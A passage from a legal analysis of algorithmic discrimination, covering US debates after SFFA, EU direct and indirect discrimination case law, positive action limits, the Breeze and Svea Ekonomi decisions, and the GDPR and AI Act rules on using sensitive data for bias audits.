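While the case was pending, Kim predicted that the Court would probably limit its ruling to higher education and not subject every form of race-consciousness to strict scrutiny. This was broadly correct, since the Court was considering policies under which race affected decisions about individual applicants. The contracting cases also fit her distinction between awareness of race and racial classification. The Tennessee judge struck down the racial presumption but not the underlying statute, which a federal appeals court had upheld in 2016 because it did not classify anyone by race. But the Court also called college admissions "zero-sum", meaning that an advantage for some applicants disadvantages others. The same is true of 200 interview places, which makes it harder to argue that a correction takes nothing from anyone.

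Kim also co-wrote the most direct response to the ruling, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). It argues that the universities in *SFFA* let race determine the outcome for some applicants, whereas a developer who compares the racial effects of several models does not make a decision about any applicant based on her race. It adds that civil rights statutes, unlike the equal protection guarantee, already require firms to avoid unnecessary disparate impacts. But it accepts that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns, so the most direct form of design 5 lacks the support of some of the strongest advocates of race-aware design.

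*SFFA* did not decide whether a developer may use race only in training, so Harned and Wallach's distinction is still available. It may not persuade judges who are wary of indirect ways to achieve a forbidden result, as the Court was when it warned universities against using essays this way. Nachbar's argument needed the least revision after the decision, because he already regarded attempts to balance outcomes as suspect.

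The strictest critics would permit none of these methods when the aim is to change a racial gap. They argue that changing a racial balance is a racial purpose whatever means a developer uses, and that the law forbids racial purposes, even benign ones. On this view, designs 3 and 5 are unlawful when the developer wants to narrow a racial gap, and so is design 4 if the developer chose the target for that reason. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion gives the clearest official version of this argument, although it concerns race-neutral changes to employment practices generally.

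This position goes further than Justice Antonin Scalia's in *Croson*. He opposed the city's racial quota but wrote that a state could favour small or new businesses to help people whom discrimination had shut out, even if some racial groups benefited more than others. The critics have to explain why a state may favour new businesses for that purpose when a developer may not choose a better training target. They could answer that helping new businesses also serves economic aims unconnected with race. A developer who replaces a bad measure of performance with a good one could make a similar argument, but a penalty on the racial gap serves only to reduce that gap.

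## Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

European Union law also has one rule about the reasons for a decision and another about its effects, but it divides cases between them differently. In the United States, a proxy that a model learns by itself normally raises only a disparate impact claim. Under EU law, using some such proxies may be direct discrimination, which an employer can hardly ever justify. For other proxies, the employer must prove that the model is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

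### What the directives cover

Most of this law consists of directives, which require each member state to pass legislation that meets a common minimum standard. Four directives matter most for AI models. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin and covers the most areas, including employment, education, healthcare, social benefits and housing. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) prohibits discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in work and vocational training. *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) prohibits sex discrimination in access to goods and services, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) prohibits it in employment.

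| | Racial or ethnic origin | Sex | Religion, disability, age, sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and vocational training | 2000/43 | 2006/54 | 2000/78 |
| Goods, services and housing | 2000/43 | 2004/113 | No directive |
| General education | 2000/43 | No directive | No directive |

A lender whose model gave disabled borrowers worse terms would therefore breach none of the four directives. National law often fills such gaps, because member states may protect more attributes in more areas. The race and employment directives also do not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. If a model gave foreign citizens lower scores, a claimant relying on the race directive would have to show that the lower scores were connected with ethnic origin.

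Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above the directives. Its list of protected attributes is longer than theirs and open-ended, but it applies only where EU law does. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* argues that the Charter could extend the ban on direct discrimination to more proxies if an EU regulation applies directly to recruitment software.

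### The definitions and their exceptions

Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably, on a protected ground, than they treat, have treated or would treat another person in a comparable situation. The word "would" allows a claimant to compare herself with a hypothetical person. If a model made the decision, her expert can test that comparison by changing only the protected characteristic in her record and running the model again.

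Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people from one group at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The practice is lawful if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. An instruction to discriminate also counts as discrimination, so an employer who tells a developer to make a model exclude a group may break the law before the model scores anyone.

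EU law provides a general justification only for indirect discrimination. The exceptions for direct discrimination are narrow, and the main ones are positive action and jobs that genuinely require a particular characteristic. For age, however, the employment directive lets member states allow employers to treat people differently for aims such as labour market policy, if the means are appropriate and necessary. A maximum recruitment age can be lawful if new staff need long training before they are useful. An employer cannot rely on this provision just to save money.

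Direct discrimination also requires no intent. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) warns computer scientists against equating it with disparate treatment in US law, because direct discrimination does not depend on moral wrongdoing and so covers more cases. The difference is greatest when a decision is based on a seemingly neutral fact. A US claimant alleging disparate treatment has to show that someone chose the fact because of its link with a protected group, whereas an EU claimant can sometimes win by showing that the link is close enough.

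### The leading cases

The Court of Justice of the EU interprets the directives when national courts ask it to, and the national court then decides the dispute. Its leading rulings on these points answer questions that also arise with learned models, although none of the rulings was about one.

In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre rejected an applicant because she was pregnant, although its selection committee considered her the most suitable. Its insurer would not have reimbursed her benefits during her absence, and the centre said it could not afford a replacement. The Court held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy. It made no difference that the motive was financial or that every candidate was a woman. The Court also held that national law could not make the employer's liability depend on proof of fault. By this reasoning,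 if a hiring model marked applicants down for signs of pregnancy, the employer probably could not defend itself by showing that nobody knew the model did so.

*Test-Achats* (2011) concerned accurate predictions. Women make fewer motor insurance claims on average, for example. The directive on goods and services let member states permit different premiums for men and women where reliable statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court struck down this exception with effect from 21 December 2012, after a challenge by a Belgian consumer association. It reasoned, fairly narrowly, that the directive had made equal premiums the rule and that an exception without a time limit contradicted that aim. The result still resembles *Manhart*, the US pension case, because in both cases a true generalisation about women did not justify charging an individual woman a different price.

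A leading ruling on neutral measures is *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). In 1999 and 2000, a Bulgarian electricity company installed meters on pylons six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, but at 1.70 metres in other districts. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, complained that she could not check whether her bills were correct.

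Nikolova was not Roma, but the Court held that the race directive also protects people who suffer a disadvantage because of someone else's ethnic origin. So if a model uses address as a proxy and marks down everyone from a Roma neighbourhood, a non-Roma applicant who lives there may also have a claim.

The high meters were neutral in form, since everyone in the district had one, but the Court held that they would still be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept them for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. Several facts suggested that it had. The company used high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma, and in other cases it had said that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering. It offered no proof of the tampering, which it called common knowledge, and it treated all the residents as potential culprits. If the Bulgarian court found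 enough evidence to presume discrimination, the company would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity.

An employer could become liable in the same way after it starts using a model. For example, an audit might reveal that the model gives low scores to applicants from mainly Roma areas. If the managers keep the model because they assume that Roma applicants are unreliable, they discriminate directly from then on, even though the developer made no such assumption. If they keep it only because it predicts performance well, the applicants would have to claim indirect discrimination or show that the proxy is too closely tied to ethnicity to count as neutral.

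The company in *CHEZ* was likely to lose on indirect discrimination as well. The Court left the final assessment to the Bulgarian judges but said the harm to residents appeared out of proportion to the company's aims. According to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height before those judges ruled.

In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid its workers individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training, but they could not tell how it had calculated them. The men earned 6.85% more than the women on average. The Court held that an employer must prove that its pay system does not discriminate if the system completely lacks transparency and a claimant shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, an article from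 the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, anticipates that claimants will use *Danfoss* against opaque algorithms.

The *Danfoss* precedent suits a hiring model whose owner cannot explain its scores. However, the women in that case had average pay figures, and a rejected applicant usually lacks comparable data. In *Meister* (2012), the Court ruled that an unsuccessful applicant had no right to information about the person hired, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence against it. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* concludes that courts could interpret the burden of proof so that applicants can start a claim without detailed knowledge of the software.

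### Whether biased models discriminate directly

Legal scholars have usually treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that this narrow focus is legally flawed and that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. If they are right, many employers would lose their main defence, that the algorithm is accurate, because accuracy cannot justify direct discrimination.

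A claimant can argue direct discrimination in two ways. The first is that a criterion is so closely tied to a protected attribute that using one amounts to using the other, as with pregnancy and sex. The second is that the attribute influenced the decision maker's thinking, consciously or not. A model does not think as a manager does, but it can learn from managers' biased decisions. If supervisors marked women down because they were women, a claimant could argue that a model trained to reproduce their ratings continues the same discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out that courts have judged unconscious bias intuitively and have left no clear test to apply to a machine.

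They therefore concentrate on criteria closely tied to a protected attribute. They propose that a claimant should prove both that the model contains a criterion with an "inextricable link" to the attribute and that this criterion significantly influenced her worse result, even if it was not the main influence. The link alone is not enough, because a model may contain information that reveals sex without using it to anyone's disadvantage.

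Several facts together can form such a link. For example, if a school admitted only boys until a certain year, only men can benefit from a model that favours people above a certain age who attended it. Attendance alone does not reveal a person's sex, because the school now has female graduates too.

Weerts and colleagues tested methods for finding these links on US census records of 48,842 people. One method was mutual information, which in their analysis ran from 0, when two facts are unrelated, to 1, when they are interchangeable. A person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271 with sex. When they cross-tabulated the two, however, they found that virtually everyone listed as a husband was male and virtually everyone listed as a wife was female. The overall score obscured these two nearly perfect proxies because it also included categories that reveal much less about sex.

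A trait that perfectly predicts a protected characteristic in the data may still not be accepted in court as a proxy for it. In these records, all 23 people whose native country was Laos were listed as Asian or Pacific Islander. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice refused to presume that everyone born in a country has the same ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues suggest that a claimant also needs a causal explanation for the match, such as that a man would not be listed as a husband if he were a woman.

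The Court has not fixed how close the link between a criterion and a protected attribute must be for direct discrimination. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs at work was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. The link was close but not perfect, since some people wear large signs for political reasons. UK courts are stricter and require that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected attribute.

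The main objection is that the argument covers relatively few models. Commuting distance, the proxy in the Xerox case, is only statistically related to race, as long hair is to sex. A model that adds up hundreds of weak correlations may contain no combination of facts that a court would recognise as inextricably linked to a protected attribute. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* replies that even when nobody can identify the proxy, a claimant might show that the protected attribute determined the decision. This would extend *CHEZ* considerably, because the judges in that case could examine what the company's staff had said about Roma, while a model trained on past ratings leaves no such statements of its own.

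*Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) proposes a narrower definition of direct discrimination: someone discriminates directly when they regard a person's protected attribute as a factor in favour of treating that person adversely. Under this definition, an employer who does not know that an AI system has learned a proxy for a protected attribute would not discriminate directly, however closely the proxy tracks the attribute. The definition clearly separates direct from indirect discrimination, but it is difficult to reconcile with the rule that direct discrimination requires no intent.

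A broad ban on direct discrimination would also make it harder to correct a biased model. A developer who uses separate cutoffs to help group B treats some people in group A less favourably on a protected ground, and her good motive is no defence. She would have to justify the cutoffs under the rules on positive action.

### Choosing a measure of disadvantage

A claimant who relies on indirect discrimination must first show a particular disadvantage. EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *CHEZ*, the Court held that the disadvantage need not be serious or obvious. It referred to earlier cases in which a neutral rule had disadvantaged far more people with the protected attribute than people without it.

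Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that no single fairness measure can capture the test for indirect discrimination. Judges decide in each case which groups to compare, which applicants or customers to count, how large the gap between groups must be and which statistics to accept. They often rely on common sense when figures are missing. A developer therefore cannot ensure that a model complies by setting one number in advance.

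They do propose a statistic called conditional demographic disparity as a common starting point for courts. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In the hiring example, B makes up 25% of those selected and 44% of those rejected. Among applicants whom the assessors rated as qualified, B makes up 25% of those selected and 40% of those rejected, so differences in qualification do not explain the whole gap. But someone still has to decide which respects are relevant, and the assessors' ratings might themselves be biased. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) also examines this statistic and equal selection rates.

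In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter and her colleagues criticise fairness measures that a perfect predictor would automatically satisfy. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, explains that such measures treat the status quo as neutral. A model that perfectly predicted the assessors' ratings would make no errors, so its error rates would be equal across groups, but it would reproduce any prejudice in the ratings. Comparing selection rates would at least expose the gap between the groups. Wachter and her colleagues think that EU law aims to reduce existing inequalities over time, so they consider measures such as equal error rates a poor guide to legality.

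The directives do not require equal selection rates. An employer may be able to justify a gap, and if the ratings are sound, closing it could mean rejecting better candidates. The criticism is strongest where there is evidence that past decisions were unfair.

### The hiring example and proportionality

Suppose A and B are ethnic groups, and a rejected applicant from B sues over the original hiring model in an EU country. B's selection rate was half of A's, which would probably be enough to require a justification. The employer would then have to prove each part of that justification, and under *CHEZ* the court would have to interpret it strictly because the case concerns ethnic origin.

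The employer first states its aim, which is to find qualified people. A court would almost certainly accept this aim, though Kelly-Lyth notes that saving money alone would probably not be enough. She also suggests that a court could reject "culture fit" as an aim, because choosing people who resemble the current staff may preserve an unequal workplace.

The model must then be appropriate, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim. It found about three times as many qualified people as a random draw would. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thinks that such predictive accuracy will often satisfy the test, and that the employer need not explain why each factor is relevant. Kelly-Lyth disagrees. She imagines a model that favours people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, because people with those traits have been promoted quickly. If managers prefer men, the model may be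 accurate only at predicting the managers' preferences. She accepts that existing case law may support Hacker but argues that courts could require an explanation. Independent evidence that the assessors' ratings reflect good work would probably help the employer more than explaining every factor in the model.

The original model is most likely to fail the necessity requirement. A practice is necessary only if no equally suitable practice with a less discriminatory effect is available, and the alternative model found just as many qualified people with a smaller gap between the groups. In Kelly-Lyth's view, an employer should adopt a less biased system if it is equally accurate and reasonably obtainable, and arguably must also make reasonable efforts to remove bias. Under Title VII, the applicant has to produce the alternative, whereas in the EU the employer has to prove necessity, which is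 hard if it never looked for other models.

Finally, the court weighs the harm against the aim. *CHEZ* requires this even when no alternative would work as well. Suppose no alternative were equally accurate, but a new, neutral work sample would lead the employer to interview 120 people from A and 80 from B, 157 of them qualified. In the United States, the employer could answer that this method finds three fewer qualified people and so is not equally effective. An EU court could accept that and still decide that three more qualified people do not justify 30 fewer interviews for B. It might also decide the other way, because a rejected job application is a less serious injury than the years of public suspicion directed at a whole district in *CHEZ*.

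Some scholars expect employers to win most of these cases. Kelly-Lyth cites Pablo Martínez-Ramil's conclusion that machine learning systems will usually pass the proportionality test. Employers may also point out that their software is less biased than the managers it replaced. That comparison is relevant, but it does not show that the employer needed the model it chose if an even less biased one was reasonably available.

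### Decisions on real systems

Discrimination can be simple to establish when a scoring system openly uses protected attributes, as a Finnish case shows. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the credit company Svea Ekonomi rejected a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area who tried to buy building materials online on credit in July 2015. He had no record of missed payments, and the company did not ask about his income. It relied on a score that reflected how often people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence had poor credit records. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

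Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company on 21 March 2018. The tribunal classed the practice as direct multiple discrimination, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. It ordered the company to stop, with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company did not appeal. The Data Protection Ombudsman separately ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to the applicant, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

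Finnish law went beyond the directives here, because EU law explicitly protects only one of the four attributes, sex, in lending. The tribunal also objected that the company had judged the man by statistics about other people and not by his own finances. Taken literally, that objection would rule out most predictive models, because even a person's own payment history is predictive only if people with similar histories tend to behave alike. The score's use of protected attributes is a firmer basis for the decision.

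A Dutch case concerned a pattern that Facebook's algorithm had learned for itself when distributing job advertisements. The Clara Wichmann Foundation and the campaign group Global Witness alleged indirect discrimination by gender and age, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights upheld the gender complaint. It found that Facebook mainly showed advertisements for "typically female professions" to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this, as Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

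The Institute's rulings are not legally binding, but this one makes it hard to treat auditing as optional. Meta was responsible for the pattern whether or not it intended it, and it could not have corrected the pattern without measuring who saw the advertisements. The directive on goods and services excludes advertising content, but that exclusion would not necessarily help a company in this position, because the complaint was about access to work.

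Meta could compare men and women because users commonly state their sex, but other companies lack the equivalent information. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) discusses a 2023 decision in which the Institute held that the dating app Breeze had good reason to suspect that its algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users, and had to prevent such discrimination. To check whether a correction works, Breeze would need to know or estimate which users have dark skin, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information.

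## Positive action and sensitive data in EU law

EU law allows positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group, only as a narrow exception to equal treatment. A developer may not need this exception if correcting a model merely stops it from discriminating. Many corrections also require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. In July 2026 the EU widened an exception that lets companies use such data for work on bias.

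### The limits of positive action

Positive action ranges from targeted job advertisements to training schemes and reserved posts. The equality directives let member states adopt measures to "prevent or compensate for disadvantages" linked to a protected attribute, but don't require them to. Some states' rules on positive action don't cover private companies, so an employer has to check national law before taking it. The Court of Justice has worked out the limits on positive action mainly in cases about women.

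In the first of these cases, two employees of Bremen's parks department competed for promotion to section manager. According to Brems (1995), in *Case Law*, the management wanted to promote Eckhard Kalanke, but gave priority to Heike Glissmann after the staff committee objected. The employer considered them equally qualified, and women were under-represented at that pay level. The Court ruled against the employer in *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995). It held that member states may help women compete on an equal footing, but that a rule giving them "absolute and unconditional priority" replaces equal opportunity with equal representation.

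The Court accepted a softer rule in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), under which the employer preferred an equally qualified woman unless reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. This condition, known as a saving clause, obliges the employer to assess every candidate individually before applying the preference. The Court also recognised that equally qualified women may have worse chances than men because of employers' prejudices.

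*Georg Badeck and Others* (2000) concerned the German state of Hesse, which required women's share of some academic posts to be at least equal to their share of the graduates, holders of higher degrees or students in each discipline. The Court allowed this, again on condition that the employer assessed all candidates individually. A similar benchmark in the hiring example would be group B's share of the qualified applicants (80 out of 260, or 31%). That would justify about 62 of the 200 interview places, more than the 50 that B received but fewer than the 80 it would get under equal selection rates.

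In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected Swedish rules under which a university could appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. A preference may therefore decide only between candidates of comparable merit. *The Neutrality Fallacy* points out that the comparison of merit can be biased. The woman in *Abrahamsson* had more administrative experience, but this did not count as decisive, and women often take on tasks that employers undervalue.

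A measure must also be proportionate. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found the programme too broad. The Institute approved a version limited to disciplines in which women made up less than 35% of the staff.

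### Separate cutoffs and fairness constraints

Suppose groups A and B are men and women, few women hold the job, and national law lets private employers take positive action. With separate cutoffs of 55% for men and 35% for women (design 6), a man who scores 54% gets no interview, while a woman who scores 36% gets one. If the scores measure merit accurately, this is the kind of preference the Court rejected in *Abrahamsson*. It is also automatic, like the preference in *Kalanke*. Under Dutch guidance, *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), using a variable that explicitly refers to a protected group is direct discrimination unless a statutory exception applies. Separate cutoffs this far apart would probably not qualify as positive action.

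*The Neutrality Fallacy* describes a narrower version that might be lawful. The employer would treat scores within, say, five percentage points of each other as equal, and prefer women only within that band. Suppose 12 men score just above the original cutoff of 45% and nine women score just below it, all within five points of one another. At most nine places could move from men to women, rather than 30, and the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would rise from 0.5 to about 0.63.

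The employer would need to justify the width of the band. A five-point difference in scores may reflect a real difference in merit if the model is typically wrong by one point, but it is weak evidence of one if the model is typically wrong by ten. To satisfy *Marschall*, a recruiter would also have to consider each man about to lose his place and be free to keep him on the list. Approving every change without looking at the applications would not be enough.

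The employer's best argument may be that it is offering interviews, not jobs. In *Badeck*, the Court also approved a rule guaranteeing interviews to qualified women where women were under-represented, because an interview only gives them a chance to compete. But that rule covered women who met the conditions for the post, while the model only estimates whether an applicant meets them.

A fairness constraint in training (design 5) makes the preference harder to see. In the hiring example, 30% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified. Unless the model predicts perfectly, it can equalise selection rates or error rates only by treating differently some men and women who have similar chances of being qualified. *The Neutrality Fallacy* describes the result as a hidden quota. The constraint is not limited to near-ties and has no saving clause, so if a court treated this design as positive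 action, the employer would probably lose.

### The neutrality argument

Employers could avoid these limits if correcting a biased model were not positive action. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Hilde Weerts and four co-authors argue that many corrections are not. Calling every correction preferential treatment assumes that the uncorrected model was neutral, but they think the data, the model's predictions and the decisions based on them are often not neutral. Kim makes a similar argument about US law.

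The argument about data concerns labels that measure the wrong thing. If a recruiter rejects women out of prejudice, the decision is discriminatory, and so is a model that learns to repeat it. Leaving the model uncorrected would preserve an unfair advantage for men. On this view, correcting the labels is part of the ordinary duty not to discriminate, even though the developer has to consider sex to do it.

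The paper extends this defence only to some methods. A developer can choose a better target, collect records differently or model the errors in the labels. But a penalty on the gap in selection rates contains no information about which labels are wrong, so it may help the wrong people or remove real differences.

A model can also be less accurate for some groups even when its labels are correct. Training minimises the total error, so a small group whose records follow a different pattern may get poor predictions. Counting that group's records more heavily can improve its predictions without making anyone else's worse, in which case nobody receives preferential treatment. However, if a cancer is more common in women, counting women's records more heavily makes the disease look more common overall than it is, and the model may overestimate risk.

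In some cases a protected attribute could be a lawful input. Heart disease can present differently in women, so a model given a patient's sex may diagnose both sexes more accurately. Adding a fixed number of points to every woman's score is much harder to defend. According to the paper, which cites the insurance case *Test-Achats*, courts would probably reject this even if it made predictions more accurate, unless sex is causally connected to the outcome.

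An employment service with accurate predictions still has to decide how to use them. Austria's service predicted jobseekers' prospects and gave less support both to people with more than a 66% chance of finding at least three months' work within seven months and to people with less than a 25% chance of finding at least six months' work within two years. The service called this system objective. Sweden used similar predictions to give extra support to the people with the worst prospects.

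A hiring cutoff also involves a value judgement. If the probabilities are accurate, interviewing everyone with at least a 45% chance of being qualified makes sense for an employer that considers missing a qualified person about 1.2 times (55/45) as bad as interviewing an unqualified one. An employer that cared more about missing qualified people would set a lower cutoff for everyone.

Decision rules can also disadvantage groups in less obvious ways. Clinics that try to minimise waiting and idle time often double-book patients whom a model expects to miss appointments, so groups with more predicted absences wait longer. The paper cites research in which minimising the worst-off group's wait instead reduced this inequality and kept scheduling about as efficient.

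The table summarises how the paper would classify the main corrections:

| Correction | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Replace a target that evidence shows is biased | Preventing discrimination |
| Collect better data or correct a known error in the labels | Preventing discrimination |
| Improve accuracy for a group that the model serves badly | Usually preventing discrimination |
| Use a protected attribute as an input without harming either group | Possibly lawful |
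| Force equal selection or error rates when base rates differ | A hidden quota, probably unlawful |
| Set separate cutoffs | A quota, lawful at most as a tie-breaker with individual assessment |

### Objections to the argument

The argument is strongest for biased labels and weakest for decision rules. Choosing a 45% cutoff reflects the employer's values, but the employer applies that cutoff to everyone. Having chosen it does not show that the employer is allowed to set a lower one for women. The paper accepts that a decision rule which explicitly favours one group could be positive action.

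An employer also needs evidence that the model was biased, which its own records usually cannot provide. A gap between men's and women's ratings looks the same in the data whether the assessors were prejudiced or the women had fewer chances to gain experience. The cause makes a large legal difference, because if the gap reflects real differences in experience, the employer may be able to justify it, and correcting for it may be positive action. To identify the cause, the employer could have new assessors rate the same work without knowing who produced it.

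Good evidence about a group may not settle an individual's claim. A good motive is no defence to direct discrimination, so an employer sued by a man would have to show that he lost only an advantage created by the biased ratings. This is fairly easy if the employer regraded everyone's work, but harder if it raised all women's ratings by an average amount, because some of those ratings were already accurate.

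Weerts and her co-authors go further and suggest a duty to take active steps against algorithmic discrimination. Developers would have to justify their choice of target and decision rule, and consider differences in accuracy. The Court of Justice has been reluctant to create such duties. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), it refused to require employers to design pension schemes that took account of the family responsibilities that kept many women from qualifying. A broad new duty would probably have to come from legislation.

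### The Breeze decision

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights gave the argument some support in its 2023 decision on Breeze, a dating app with about 30,000 active users a month. Breeze shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, so users depend heavily on the algorithm's choices. On many other apps, people can keep rejecting suggestions until they find someone they like.

Breeze's algorithm learned from profile texts and users' past likes. It had no access to photographs or information about ethnicity. After some users complained that their suggestions lacked diversity, Breeze checked and concluded that the app was probably showing dark-skinned people less often. Breeze said this was because most users were light-skinned, people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity, and the algorithm favoured profiles with a high chance of a match.

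An algorithm of this kind can greatly magnify a small difference in preferences. Suppose users like 10% of the light-skinned profiles they see and 8% of otherwise similar dark-skinned ones. If the app showed each user only the few profiles most likely to be liked each day, it might show hardly any dark-skinned people. The Institute accepted that users may choose whom to date, but held that the company was responsible for its algorithm.

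Breeze asked whether it could adjust the algorithm to promote diversity, and how far it could raise dark-skinned users' chances of a match. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the Institute found indirect discrimination, because the algorithm did not use ethnicity directly. Breeze had offered no justification for the effect, so the Institute held that the company had to remove it. Removing it would not be positive action, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

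The Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions without a statistical test of the algorithm. It also did not decide whether Breeze could have justified the effect, for example by showing that the algorithm produced many more matches than any fairer alternative. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think such a defence might have succeeded.

Relying heavily on *Breeze* would be risky for an employer. Dating apps don't rank people by merit, so the Institute did not have to address the rule in *Abrahamsson*. Having a profile shown less often is also a smaller loss than having a job application rejected. The decision best supports an employer that can show its model exaggerates a difference between groups, as Breeze suspected its algorithm did.

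### Sensitive data under the GDPR

To measure such an effect, a company needs data about its users. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer can compare the results of men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Comparing ethnic or religious groups requires one of the exceptions in Article 9. Estimating ethnicity from surnames, as Meta does in the United States, probably does not avoid the ban, because the Court of Justice has held that the ban also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly.

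Explicit consent is one exception, but a job applicant may fear that refusing will harm her chances, so her consent may not be freely given. People who refuse may also differ from those who agree, which would distort the audit. Another exception allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for it.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, supplied such a legal basis in 2024. Its Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers are roughly what developers are elsewhere, and high-risk systems include those used for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. The provision had six conditions:

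1. Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
5. The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
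6. The developer's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Some of these conditions make auditing harder. Read literally, the fourth could prevent a developer from giving ethnicity data to an independent auditor. Under the fifth, a developer that corrects a model and deletes the data may have to collect it again after retraining. Deletion protects applicants' privacy but also destroys evidence that a rejected applicant might later need.

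### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 10(5) did not cover an employer that used someone else's model, or a dating app like Breeze, which is not a high-risk system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to fill these gaps through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. It also proposed to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, supported the wider scope but not the looser test. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) asked legislators to restore the strict necessity test and to limit the exception for other systems to cases where bias could do serious harm. It also asked for examples of such systems. The European Disability Forum also called the change problematic in its briefing (EDF, 2026).

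The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), restored strict necessity. Its new Article 4a replaces Article 10(5), which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows as deleted. Article 4a keeps the six conditions for developers of high-risk systems and extends the permission to companies that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. For these additional groups, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The regulation gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits.

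| Date | Effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments entered into force, including Article 4a |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties begin for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Most duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems already in use by public authorities |

The regulation gives no separate starting date for Article 4a, which allows companies to process sensitive data to look for bias. The article belongs to a chapter of the AI Act that already applied, so companies can apparently use it now. But the duty to examine a recruitment system's training data for bias, originally due in August 2026, starts only in December 2027.

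These duties will not apply to a recruitment model already on the market in December 2027 unless its developer later changes the design significantly or it is intended for public authorities. Adding a fairness constraint might count as a significant change, which would give the developer a reason to leave an old model unchanged. The equality directives offer some protection because they apply to the use of a model whatever its age.

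Companies that rely on Article 4a must still comply with the rest of the GDPR, as the EDPB and EDPS stressed, and data protection authorities remain responsible for supervising them. In July 2026, EU legislators were still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Lawful data and unlawful corrections

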